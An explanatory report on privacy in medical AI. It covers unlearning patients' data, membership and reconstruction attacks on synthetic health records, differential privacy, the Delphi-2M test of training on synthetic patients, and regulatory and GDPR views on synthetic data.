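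The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research and controls access to large collections of human genomic data. Under a 2025 rule, researchers with access to this data may not release generative models trained on it, or keep such models after the approved project ends. The NIH treats the model as a derivative of the data, so the restrictions on the data also apply to the model. This is simpler than the European approach because nobody has to test each model for leaks, but it also keeps safe models from other researchers and from patients who might benefit.

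### Removing one patient from a model

A hospital can delete a patient's X-ray from an archive in seconds, but removing its influence from a trained detector is harder because the image slightly changed many parameters that thousands of other images also changed. Retraining without the image is certain to remove its influence, and although this is very expensive for models like Meta's, it is feasible for a small detector.

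Developers can plan for removal by, for example, dividing the patients into 20 groups, training a separate model on each, and combining the 20 predictions. When a patient withdraws, the developers retrain only the model for that patient's group, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model is trained on only 5% of the patients, so most of the models may have no examples of a rare fracture to learn from.

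Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead, for example by training it to do worse on the record in question. This takes much less computation than retraining but is hard to get right. Too small an adjustment leaves traces of the record, while too large an adjustment damages the model's performance on similar patients and can make it so unusually bad at this record that an attacker notices the removal. The best check is to compare the result with a model retrained without the patient, but that requires the retraining the method is supposed to avoid. Researchers have also recovered supposedly unlearned text from language models by compressing the models or briefly training them on related material.

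Ordinary further training is not a reliable way to remove memorised text from a model. Li and colleagues took a medical language model that had memorised passages of clinical guidelines and trained it further on exam questions. When prompted with long openings from the guidelines, the original and retrained versions could both reproduce 87% of the passages that at least one of them could. With shorter openings, the overlap was roughly 60% to 70%. The study tested guidelines rather than patient records, but a developer should not assume that new training will overwrite a patient's notes.

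The EDPB treats unlearning as a useful safeguard but does not declare any method sufficient. It suggests that developers let people report outputs that repeat their data, along with the prompts that produced them, so developers can reproduce the leak and try to remove it. Such reports help when a chatbot recites someone's address, but they do little for a patient who has no access to the hospital's detector and cannot know what it stores.

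If a patient withdraws consent after the fracture detector is finished, the hospital has nothing to erase from a detector that passes the anonymity test. If the detector fails the test and the hospital has no other legal basis for keeping her data, retraining it without her images is the only way the hospital could readily prove that it had removed her data. Removal will be hardest when a patient's fracture is rare, because the detector is then most likely to have retained information about her and has the fewest other images to replace what it learned from hers.

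## How synthetic records are made and what attackers recover from them

A hospital that cannot show that its trained model is anonymous can keep the model private and release only artificial patients sampled from it. No row in such a dataset describes a real person, but experiments since 2020 have shown that attacks can still expose real patients, most clearly unusual ones. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) quotes a claim by the European Commission's research centre that the method makes any attack "virtually impossible", which these experiments refute.

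### Fitting, sampling and checking

Suppose a clinic wants to replace this table with an artificial one:

| Patient | Age | Diagnosis | Nights in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 50 | Asthma | 1 |
| 2 | Under 50 | Asthma | 2 |
| 3 | Under 50 | Asthma | 2 |
| 4 | Under 50 | Fracture | 3 |
| 5 | 50 or over | Fracture | 6 |
| 6 | 50 or over | Fracture | 8 |
| 7 | 50 or over | Fracture | 8 |
| 8 | 50 or over | Porphyria | 60 |

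The clinic first fits a model to the real rows, one column at a time. Half the patients are under 50. Of these, three quarters have asthma and one quarter have a fracture. Of the older patients, three quarters have a fracture and one quarter have porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. The model then records how long patients of each age group and diagnosis stayed. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues, 2025) explains that Synthpop, a free program, also models one column at a time but uses decision trees or regressions instead of simple counts.

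To make an artificial patient, the program draws an age, then a diagnosis from those recorded for that age, then a length of stay. The first row might be "under 50, asthma, 2 nights". The clinic repeats this eight times. To check the result, it can compare averages and frequencies with those in the real data, or train a classifier to tell real rows from artificial ones. If the classifier fails, the artificial rows are realistic.

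The row about asthma matches patients 2 and 3 exactly, but it reveals little because such patients are common. Patient 8 is at greater risk. On average, half the artificial rows will describe older patients, and a quarter of those will have porphyria, always with a stay of 60 nights because that is the only porphyria stay in the training data. Each row therefore has a one in eight chance of copying patient 8, and a table of eight rows has a 66% chance of containing at least one copy. Porphyria could not have appeared in the table if patient 8 had not been in the data.

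A cruder model that draws each column independently would copy patient 8 in only one row in 128. But it would also generate young asthma patients who stay for 60 nights, and the word "porphyria" could still identify patient 8.

Larger generators use the same steps with more flexible models. A Bayesian network represents which columns depend on which others. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one neural network to produce records and another to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models turn random noise into records, and some newer generators write a record value by value, as a chatbot writes text. All of them smooth over details that a simple table of counts would keep, but they can memorise training records, as the image generators trained on X-rays did.

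### Records built from rules

A developer can also make artificial patients without using anyone's records. For example, if published statistics show that 8% of adults have diabetes and a third of those take insulin, a program can assign diabetes to each artificial adult with a probability of 8%, and insulin to a third of those with diabetes. Attackers can learn no more about a patient from these records than from the published statistics.

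The drawback is that the records contain only the relationships the developer wrote in. If a drug works badly in diabetics with kidney disease, a model trained on the artificial patients cannot learn this unless the developer included it as a rule. Both kinds of record are called "synthetic data", so a buyer should ask which kind a vendor means when it calls its data safe.

Even statistics can reveal too much if they are detailed enough. The first membership inference attack, in 2008, used published genetic averages to detect whether a person's DNA was in the underlying data (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, *The DCR Delusion*, 2025). The rest of this section covers records sampled from a model trained on real people's data.

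### The membership game

*Synthetic Data* (Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso, 2020), presented at a security conference in 2022, made the first quantitative comparison between synthetic data and older ways of anonymising records. Its experiment is a game between an attacker and a data holder.

The attacker chooses a target whose record she knows. The data holder draws 999 other records and tosses a coin to decide whether to add the target's record or a random person's. He trains a generator on these 1,000 records and gives the attacker 1,000 synthetic records it produced. She must guess from them whether the target's record was in the training data, which she could check directly if he had released the real records.

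The attacker first practises on generators she trains herself, which researchers call shadow models. She has the original generator's training code and 10,000 records of similar people, from which she draws training sets. She trains shadow models on each set with and without the target's record, then trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart by their averages, frequencies or correlations.

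Stadler and colleagues define the privacy gain as 1 minus the difference between the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates. If the attacker says "member" in 90% of the games where the target was present and 10% of those where the target was absent, the gain is 0.2. A gain of 1 means the synthetic data gave her no help, and 0 means it protected the target no better than publishing the original data would have.

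The researchers tested three generators without formal privacy protection: one that draws columns independently, a Bayesian network and a GAN called CTGAN. They used hospital discharge records from Texas and an extract from the US census. From each dataset they chose five random people and five outliers, such as patients with very high bills or unusually severe illness.

The random targets had gains close to 1, but the outliers' gains were much lower. Under the simplest attack, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 across the three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, so the attacker was almost never wrong about that patient.

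The protection was also hard to predict. The generator that draws columns independently is not designed to preserve correlations. Yet an attack based on correlations reduced that generator's lowest gain on the census data from 0.64 to below 0.32, and a different person became the most exposed. A hospital therefore cannot tell from a generator's design which patients the generator will protect.

For comparison, Stadler and colleagues applied a traditional procedure described by NHS England. It groups categories, makes dates and places less precise, caps extreme numbers and deletes rows with rare values. Patients whose rows it deleted were well protected, but the other three Texas outliers had gains of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. The Bayesian network protected those three better, but one of the patients whose row the traditional procedure deleted had a gain of 0.62 with the network,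 compared with 1 under the traditional procedure.

The synthetic records were also less useful. A model that predicted patients' risk of death was right 72.2% of the time when trained on the original records, 70.5% when trained on the traditionally anonymised records and 68.0% when trained on the Bayesian network's output. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data did not offer a better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than traditional anonymisation.

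The experiment used ten targets per dataset, half of them chosen for being unusual, so its results cannot be used to estimate how many patients a typical release exposes, but they do refute the claim that synthetic data expose nobody.

### Why distance checks miss leaks

Many vendors check for leaks by measuring how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. The most common measure, distance to closest record, finds the nearest training record to each synthetic record and to each real patient record kept out of training. The dataset passes if the closest 5% of synthetic records are no closer to the training data than the closest 5% of held-out records. Vendors often also count exact copies and compare each synthetic record's distance to its nearest training record with its distance to the second nearest. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that half of the leading vendors rely on such checks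 alone.

Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 datasets with three older generators, using three sources of real data. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and source, every dataset passed all three checks, yet membership attacks still succeeded against many people. To check that they had not just picked easy targets, the researchers attacked all 1,000 people in one training set. On a scale where 0.5 is a random guess and 1 is perfect, the attack scored at least 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

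The most exposed person in the study was the only one in the census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When CTGAN trained on this person's record, 92% of its synthetic datasets contained that value, compared with none when it trained without the record. The distance check missed this because it treats all columns alike. A synthetic row with the Dutch value usually differed from the real person's record in most other columns, so it was not the closest row to that record. The clinic's porphyria patient would be exposed in the same way.

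Newer generators have the same problem. Yao and colleagues also tested two diffusion models, and all the datasets these models generated passed the distance check. But for most of these datasets, an attack that used only generated data identified more than 5% of the training records with no false alarms.

Measuring the distance between synthetic and real records can also raise false alarms about privacy. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that synthetic records may lie close to real ones simply because the real people are alike. If many real asthma patients stay for two nights, a synthetic patient who does the same would look suspicious, even though removing any one real patient would hardly change the chance of producing that record.

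Ganev and De Cristofaro give an extreme example of how the test can fail. If a company published exact copies of all the held-out patients' records, which make up half of its real data, the dataset would still pass, because the copies are no closer to the training records than the originals are.

### Testing the tests

To find out which measures detect leaks, Plasencia Palacios and colleagues put leaks into datasets. In one test they mixed in a known share of real records, from none to all, and in another they overfitted the generators. Most measures, including distance to closest record, rose as the leak grew. This is compatible with Yao and colleagues' findings, because a distance check can detect wholesale copying and still miss one patient's rare value.

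Some measures failed badly on the Texas hospital data. DOMIAS, a membership attack that looks for places where synthetic records are denser than they should be, scored only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the dataset contained every real training record. For an overfitted generator, counting exact copies scored 0.02, while an attack that looks for combinations of values unique to one patient scored 0.67. A hospital that ran only DOMIAS or only the copy count could easily have released the data.

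Membership attacks with shadow models are more sensitive but take a lot of computation. Scassola, Coser and Saccani, who work for Aindo, a company that sells synthetic data, needed 1,200 training runs for one such attack in *ReMIA* (2026). They propose a test that needs only two. The tester splits the real records into two groups, trains a generator on each, and trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart. The classifier then predicts which group each real record came from. If it does better than chance, the synthetic data must carry traces of particular records.

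ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator, compared with three for the distance check. Its scores correlated with those of shadow-model attacks on a typical person, but had almost no correlation with those of attacks on the most unusual person, which were 16 percentage points higher on average. ReMIA is therefore a good way to compare generators with little computation, but a hospital should not use it to decide whether its most unusual patients are safe.

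Scassola and colleagues also disagree with Stadler and colleagues about the trade-off between privacy and data quality. They found that some generators gave more realistic data than a method that adds noise to each record, at the same level of risk. However, this was a different traditional method from the one Stadler and colleagues used, and every generator without a significant risk in Scassola and colleagues' tests produced poor data. Both groups found that more privacy meant lower quality, so they disagree mostly about how well synthetic data compare with the alternatives.

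In a different kind of attack, the attacker uses what they already know about a person to try to infer something they don't, such as a diagnosis. A guess that follows from general patterns is not a leak, as under the EDPB's No Inference criterion. In *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, Francis and Wagner (2025) give the example of an attacker who predicts the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy by always answering "male". They compare each attack with the best prediction someone could make from the original data without the target's record.

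As in membership inference, average accuracy here can hide a few exposed people. Francis and Wagner therefore also measured accuracy on the attacker's most confident guesses, and found that more than a quarter of the attacks were risky even though the older method had rated them safe.

### Patients blended from their neighbours

Some generators used in health care pick a real patient, find the most similar patients and blend them into an artificial one, rather than learning a model of the whole dataset. In *Neighborhood Watch*, Lautraite, Allard and colleagues (2026) attacked three such methods: SMOTE, Avatar and Simulant. Hospitals and government agencies use a commercial product based on Avatar, and researchers have used it to publish data on people with multiple sclerosis.

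SMOTE places each artificial patient somewhere on the straight line between two real ones:

artificial = first patient + λ × (second patient − first patient)

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the first patient is 60 years old with a tumour score of 4, the second is 70 with a score of 8, and λ is 0.4, the artificial patient is 64 with a score of 5.6. Avatar does much the same when it blends only two neighbours, as it did for the multiple sclerosis data.

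An attacker can use this geometry to recover real patients. Two artificial patients made from the same pair of real patients define the line through that pair. The line from another pair that shares one of those real patients crosses the first line at the shared patient. Lautraite and colleagues looked for crossings close to the artificial patients and kept the points that came up most often.

The attack recovered 122 of the 449 real records, about a quarter, in a public dataset of breast tumour patients, and 80% of the proposed records were correct. Avatar's own privacy measure did not reveal this risk. It showed that for 98% of the real patients, the nearest artificial patient was not the one made from them, but the attack does not depend on finding the nearest patient.

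The attack worked much less well on data from an HIV drug trial with 2,139 patients. It recovered only ten records after filtering, and more than 95% of its proposals were wrong. The breast tumour data have only ten columns, all categorical, so a crossing point is more likely to match a real patient exactly. The researchers did not attack the published multiple sclerosis records, so it is unclear which result better indicates the risk to those patients.

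Blending more neighbours reduces the risk but does not remove it. With ten neighbours, an attacker who held all the original HIV trial records could match 29% of Avatar's artificial patients to the real patient each came from. Random guessing would succeed about once in 2,000 attempts. Lautraite and colleagues acknowledge that nobody who already had the originals would need this attack, and offer it as a measure of how strongly the artificial records remain tied to real people. Under 3% of Simulant's artificial patients could be matched.

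### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D′ lacks one patient. A training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

P is a probability over the random noise that the algorithm adds, and e is about 2.718. The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one patient can change the result, so a smaller ε gives better protection. δ is a very small allowance for failure and is set to zero here. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.

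The formula leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S contain every result that would make the attacker say "member". If the patient was in the data, the probability of S is the attacker's true-positive rate. If the patient was not, it is her false-positive rate. The true-positive rate can therefore be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. For an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members, this gives:

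| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Over 99.99% |

For the last two rows, multiplying 1% by e^ε gives more than 100%, so the limit comes from swapping D and D′ and has no practical use. An ε of 1 protects patients well. If a hospital trains on 1,000 of a region's 100,000 patients, an attacker who wrongly flags 990 non-members will correctly flag at most about 27 members, so anyone flagged can plausibly deny having been in the data.

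The clinic could get this protection by adding noise to its counts before sampling. If it used a privacy budget of 1 for the number of porphyria patients, the noise would typically be about one patient, so the true count of one might come out as zero or two. The same noise would make no visible difference to a count of 5,000 asthma patients.

After training a generator this way, the hospital can sample from it as often as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee. Training another generator on the same patients does weaken it. Two generators with an ε of 1 each add up to an ε of 2, which raises the limit in the example from 2.7% to 7.4%. The hospital must also decide what counts as one person's data. If each row is a hospital admission and the guarantee covers one row with an ε of 1, a patient with ten admissions has an effective ε of 10.

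### What the guarantee costs and how it fails

Differential privacy makes models worse for rare patients. Stadler and colleagues found one outlier whose record raised the chance of a correct prediction for a similar patient by 19 percentage points. With a differentially private generator at an ε of 1, the benefit fell to two points. The accuracy of their mortality model also fell, to 62.0% even at an ε of 10, which gives weaker privacy. The loss was smaller when they trained the generator on 5,000 records instead of 1,000.

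Developers often accept a large ε to keep their data useful. Ganev and De Cristofaro say that real deployments usually set it between 1 and 20, and that researchers and regulators have not agreed on a safe value. Across much of this range, the mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn is too weak to be useful. A large ε may still help in practice. Scassola and colleagues attacked the most unusual person in the census data and scored 51%, barely better than chance, against a differentially private generator with an ε of 10. With an ε of 1,000 they scored 80%. But a developer that relies on such results is assuming that new attacks won't do better than those tried so far, and differential privacy was meant to make that assumption unnecessary.

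Mistakes in the software can void the guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested two differentially private generators with an ε of 0.1, which should have ensured a privacy gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had gains below 0.1. The programs had read the list of possible categories and the highest and lowest values directly from the patients' records, without adding noise. In the clinic's table, this would reveal the word "porphyria" and the maximum of 60 nights, both from patient 8's record.

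The researchers corrected the programs by taking the categories and ranges from other sources, which gave most outliers the promised protection. But outside ranges may fit the data badly. With them, even the Bayesian network without added noise produced average accommodation charges above $218,000, when the true average was about $10,000. Taking the ranges from the patients' records removed most of this error but exposed the outliers again. A hospital with a unique dataset may have no good outside source for the ranges.

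Simulant's developers also claimed that it provides differential privacy, but Lautraite and colleagues reject the claim. Simulant multiplies each value by a random number close to 1, so a value of zero stays zero and receives no protection. It also adds no noise when it chooses which patients to blend. Expert review reduces the risk of such mistakes, but Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that researchers have found subtle bugs even in well-tested software libraries.

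### How much an attacker needs to know

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, several of whom also work for Aindo, argue that attackers seldom have the access to a generator that the strongest attacks require. The attacker in the membership game knows the target's whole record, has the training code and holds the records of thousands of similar people. Yao and colleagues trained 1,000 shadow models for each target, which a casual attacker would not do. Someone who already has a patient's full record from an HIV trial does not need a membership attack to learn that the patient has HIV.

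Researchers have tested this objection by taking away the attacker's advantages. *Synthetic is all you need* (2023) removed the need for records of similar people, but according to Scassola and colleagues this made the attack considerably slower and less successful. DOMIAS doesn't need the generator but still needs records of similar people. It detected a risk in 22 of the 33 combinations in the ReMIA study, usually with a weaker signal than the shadow-model attack on outliers. The objection is therefore partly right, because an attacker who knows less usually recovers less. But some of the knowledge is easy to get. For example, Texas publishes the hospital records that Stadler and colleagues used.

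The attack on Avatar is the best answer to the objection. The attacker needs only the synthetic table, the name of the method and the number of neighbours, and does not need a target, similar records or access to the hospital's computers. The studies that published the multiple sclerosis data state both the method and the number of neighbours. All the attacks by Lautraite and colleagues ran in under an hour on a laptop.

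The objection also carries more weight when access to the data is restricted. A hospital that lets a few named researchers use synthetic records on a secure server can reasonably discount an attacker who would need 1,000 training runs. If it publishes the records online, it has to consider everyone who may download them, and it cannot recall the copies when someone finds a better attack. Lautraite and colleagues withheld the code for their reconstruction attack because synthetic health records that may be vulnerable to it are already public.

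## How well synthetic patients replace real ones: the Delphi-2M test

Synthetic records that withstand every attack are still of little use to a developer if models trained on them fail on real patients. Researchers can check this by training one model on real records and another on synthetic ones, then testing both on real patients whose records they held back. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for Delphi-2M, a model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's medical history. The model trained on synthetic records did almost as well as the one trained on real records, though the test left out some of the hardest questions.

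### How Delphi-2M generates a life history

Delphi-2M was trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British study of about half a million volunteers. Each person's record lists their diagnoses and the age at which each first appeared. Like Foresight, the model predicts the next event from earlier ones, but it also predicts how long it will be until that event occurs.

At any age, the model assigns a rate, λ, to each of 1,256 diagnoses and to death. The probability that event i comes next is its share of the total:

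P(next event is i) = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

The average wait for the next event is 1 divided by the sum of the yearly rates. If a man of 60 has yearly rates of 0.06 for high blood pressure, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.01 for death, and no other risks, the total is 0.1. His average wait is therefore ten years, and the next event has a 60% chance of being high blood pressure. The program draws an event and a waiting time at random, adds them to his history, and recalculates the rates. Because rates also change as healthy people age, the researchers inserted "no event" markers into the histories, about one every five years, and the model updates the rates at each marker.

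Shmatko and colleagues generated 400,000 synthetic health histories from birth, starting each with only a randomly assigned sex. They then trained a second model, with the same design and settings as Delphi-2M, on these histories alone.

### What the second model lost

The researchers scored both models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a person who develops a disease above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They compared people of the same sex and similar age so that a model could not score well just by ranking older people higher. On 100,639 real participants kept out of training, Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 and the second model 0.74. The paper reports a gap of three percentage points, presumably because of rounding. With either gap, the second model kept roughly nine tenths of Delphi-2M's advantage over guessing.

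Some of the loss may come from missing information rather than poor imitation. Delphi-2M uses smoking, drinking and body weight but does not generate them, so the second model could not learn their effects from the synthetic patients. However, an average over so many diseases could hide a large loss on a few rare ones.

The test also cannot reveal errors that the artificial lives share with UK Biobank. Its volunteers are more affluent, better educated and more often white than the British population. They had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, and lives sampled from birth presumably contain very few deaths among young adults. Delphi-2M also learned quirks in how UK Biobank collected its records. It predicts a sepsis rate eight times higher for people who have any other hospital record than for those who have none, partly because hospital data were missing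 for some participants. The held-out participants came from the same study, so the test does not penalise a model that inherits such quirks.

Shmatko and colleagues applied the original Delphi-2M, without retraining, to 1.93 million Danes. Its average score was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. Both scores are below 0.76 because the model had to predict illness at least a year ahead. The Danish test did not include the model trained on synthetic data, so it is unclear whether synthetic training would reduce accuracy more outside UK Biobank.

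### The real people behind the artificial ones

The second model never processed a real person's record, but Delphi-2M, which generated its training data, processed more than 400,000. Using those records still required permission, which here rested on the participants' written consent and UK Biobank's approval. Synthetic data can reduce the number of developers who handle real records afterwards.

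Shmatko and colleagues also found that the synthetic histories were no more similar to the training records than the held-out participants' histories were. But this is a distance check, and Yao and colleagues found that such checks miss leaks.

UK Biobank restricts sharing of the artificial lives. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers may not give anyone a trained model that can generate participant-level records, real or synthetic, because this is equivalent to giving them the data. Under its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories*, researchers should make synthetic data from summary statistics, not from individual records. Read strictly, this would prevent anyone from publishing the 400,000 lives. Shmatko and colleagues released a small sample with their code, but only for testing that the code runs. A developer who wants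 the full model has to apply to UK Biobank, as it would for the real records.

### Tests on hospital records

Two other studies trained models on synthetic hospital or clinical records and tested them on real patients. *A novel pipeline for realistic synthetic longitudinal EHR data generation* (Josling, Diouf and Khanna, 2026) used data from 2,409 people in an Alzheimer's study, 46,520 American intensive care patients and 3.5 million hospital patients in Queensland, Australia. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) used records from Columbia University's medical center in New York to generate about 3.7 million synthetic patients.

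| Real records | Prediction | AUC, real training data | AUC, synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's study | Alzheimer's diagnosis at the next visit | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Intensive care | Death in hospital | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Queensland | Return to the emergency department within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Columbia | Readmission of heart failure patients within 30 days | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Columbia | Hospital admission within two years | 0.76 | 0.76 |
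| Columbia | Stroke within a year of a heart rhythm diagnosis | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Columbia | Bypass surgery within a year of a heart disease diagnosis | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The losses are small, and Josling and colleagues found the closest match where they had the most patients. The Columbia figures come from logistic regression, a simple statistical method that needs only broad patterns, so they are less impressive than they look. A large model the researchers trained on the real records predicted hospital admission with an AUC of 0.85, well above the 0.76 in the table. Delphi-2M's test was more demanding in this respect because the model trained on synthetic data had the same design as the one trained on real data.

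AUC can also hide a failure that matters to patients. In intensive care, the model trained on real records flagged 77% of the patients who died, while the model trained on synthetic records flagged only 53%. Since the two ranked patients almost equally well, a hospital could flag more of the patients who will die by lowering the second model's alarm threshold, but it would need real patients' records to find the right threshold.

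AUC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are correct. A model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would rank patients in the same order and keep its AUC, but doctors might treat many people unnecessarily. *Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) tested calibration with four synthetic data generators. The original dataset was itself a simulation of 50,000 adults, built from published Australian statistics, so the researchers knew the true relationships in it. They fitted models of heart disease risk and measured how far each model's calibration slope fell from 1, the value at which predicted risks rise in step with observed ones.

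With the best generator, the error was 0.05 for the whole population, about the same as with the original data. When Kuo and colleagues divided people into five groups by social disadvantage, the error rose to between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original data. A developer that checked only the overall figure would have missed the larger errors within groups.

### Rare diseases and small groups

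Before they could train their generator, Josling and colleagues had to merge diagnosis codes that appeared fewer than 50 times in the Queensland data into broader categories. After generating the synthetic patients, they gave each one in a category a specific code at random, weighted by how common that code was among real patients of the same sex. The synthetic records therefore contain rare diseases, but mostly without the earlier illnesses that distinguish one rare disease from another in its category, so a model trained on them could not learn those warning signs. About 14% of the real diagnosis codes were missing from the synthetic records.

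Even fairly common sequences of events appeared less often in the artificial data. About 15% of real Queensland patients with a diabetes complication were later diagnosed with dangerously low blood sugar, compared with 10% of the artificial ones. In the Columbia data, 0.18% of real patients met a strict definition of three years' continuous diabetes treatment, compared with 0.11% of artificial patients.

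Josling and colleagues also measured whether their models detected true cases equally well in different groups. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the gap between ethnic groups in intensive care grew from 0.49 with real training data to 0.60 with synthetic data. In the Alzheimer's study, the gap between men and women grew from 0.01 to 0.17, though this estimate is uncertain because the study was so small. The gaps in Queensland hardly changed. This suggests that synthetic data are most likely to harm small groups when the original dataset is also small.

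Developers sometimes try to correct an imbalance by generating extra patients from the underrepresented group. A generator trained on three patients with a disease can produce 3,000 more, but their records add no new information about the disease. *SynthCraft* tested this approach for ethnic groups in a US health survey, and accuracy fell both overall and within the groups. There was little room for improvement, since the original models already worked well for every group.

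The evidence from images is mixed. According to *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, a classifier trained on synthetic X-rays had an AUC gap of 0.014 between racial groups, against 0.030 to 0.075 for models trained on real ones. An image generator may be able to combine signs of disease learned from one group with the anatomy of another. But in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, adding up to 565,000 synthetic X-rays to 66,000 real ones did not improve accuracy on other images from the same collection.

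Differential privacy makes models worse for rare patients, and it can also make them worse for whole groups. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) cites earlier findings that noise added during training reduces accuracy most for under-represented groups. Whatever method developers use, they should check each group separately, as *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) advises. For rare diseases, this requires data from real patients with the disease, which the developer may have lacked in the first place.

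### Testing software, teaching and planning

Many tasks do not need such accuracy. UK Biobank publishes an artificial dataset, similar in size and layout to its real one, so that engineers can test their systems. Its values are random, so it may include women with prostate cancer or people who receive medical care after they die. These errors do not affect a test of whether a database loads, but they would ruin a medical model trained on the data. Generators trained on real records make fewer of these mistakes, and some let developers write rules that forbid impossible combinations.

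Students can use artificial patient records to learn data cleaning and analysis, and distorted results do no harm if nobody mistakes them for medical findings. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026) builds artificial patients from public teaching material instead of hospital records, so anyone can test an AI system on cases with known answers.

Synthetic records can also speed up study planning. A company that expects to wait eight months or more for records from the European Health Data Space could write and correct its software on synthetic ones in the meantime. It could also roughly estimate the effects it might find, since Josling and colleagues' synthetic data usually preserved the direction and approximate size of effects. Synthetic records are less reliable for estimating how many patients have a condition. Dementia affected 0.4% of the real Queensland patients but 0.2% of the synthetic ones,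 so a planner would expect half as many cases as there are. The synthetic data also lost the weekly and yearly patterns in emergency visits, so it is unsuitable for planning staffing.

Training the final model on synthetic records alone is harder to justify. Adding synthetic records to real ones raised the AUC in all four Columbia tasks, but by at most 1.5 percentage points, and made no difference in Queensland.

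### What medical device regulators accept

A developer that wants to sell a diagnostic model must show that the model works on the patients it is meant for. If the developer trains and tests the model on synthetic patients from the same generator, the model may score well only because it has learned the generator's patterns, including its errors.

*Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest regulatory advice on using synthetic data in place of real data. It sets out the views of an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, and the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation, but is not official MHRA guidance. The group says synthetic data should supplement established evidence, and that a submission should rely on them alone only with "a very strong justification". It also says manufacturers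 should depend on them less for riskier devices, and that those who do depend on them may have to collect more evidence from real patients once the device is on sale.

The group sees good reasons to use synthetic data for comparing models under the same conditions, filling gaps in real datasets, and testing rare but dangerous situations. Its advice covers tables of patient data, not images, so it does not directly apply to a fracture detector.

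Reich and colleagues also say that manufacturers should put accuracy before privacy when they generate the data. They recommend protecting patients by restricting access rather than by adding noise or suppressing unusual values. This makes sense for a device that has to work on unusual patients, but it removes much of the practical advantage of synthetic records, because the manufacturer will again be working with sensitive data that it cannot freely share.

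The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is studying how synthetic data could help developers and regulators. FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* cites the cost of real data, privacy restrictions and the rarity of some diseases as reasons. In December 2025 the agency also said it would accept evidence from de-identified real records in certain device applications without requiring data that identify each patient, according to AJMC's *FDA to Accept Deidentified Real-World Evidence for Select Medical Device Applications* (2025). Manufacturers therefore have less need for synthetic substitutes in those applications.

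## The legal status of synthetic health records

The GDPR always applies when a hospital makes synthetic records from real patients' records. It also applies to the generator if the generator still contains personal data, and to the synthetic records themselves unless they are anonymous. Synthetic records must pass the same test of anonymity as the coded prescriptions in the IQVIA case. A developer who trains only on synthetic records may therefore still be subject to the GDPR.

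### Making the records

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues note that a hospital needs a legal basis and an exception allowing it to use health data before it can train a generator on patient records, whether or not the output is personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office takes a similar view, according to Baker McKenzie's *Synthetic data in healthcare privacy panacea or just hype*. It regards synthetic data as a way to use less personal information, but says developers will generally need some real data to set realistic parameters. A developer can avoid using patient records only by building artificial patients from published statistics.

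The EDPB's draft guidance on permission to anonymise also applies to making synthetic records. A research team that makes a synthetic copy of its data to test code for an existing project can normally rely on that project's permission. A hospital that sells synthetic patient records to AI companies needs a new justification. If those records later prove not to be anonymous, the hospital will have disclosed health data and its customers will have processed it, perhaps without any legal basis.

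According to the EDPB, a company that relies on legitimate interest can strengthen its case in the balancing test by deleting the real records as soon as it has made anonymous ones. Hospitals can rarely do the same, because they need the records to treat patients.

### Judging the generator or the dataset

The fitted generator is a trained model, so it is anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone obtaining patients' data from it is insignificant. Until about 2022, companies usually generated one dataset and then discarded the generator. Many now let customers query it, order unlimited records and specify the kind of patient. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that an assessment of anonymity should therefore cover the generator and everything it could produce, rather than one dataset.

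One of the clinic's eight patients had porphyria, a rare disease, and a synthetic table of eight rows had a 66% chance of mentioning it. In the other 34% of cases, the clinic might conclude that its method was safe. A customer who ordered ten tables would almost certainly find the disease mentioned in at least one of them.

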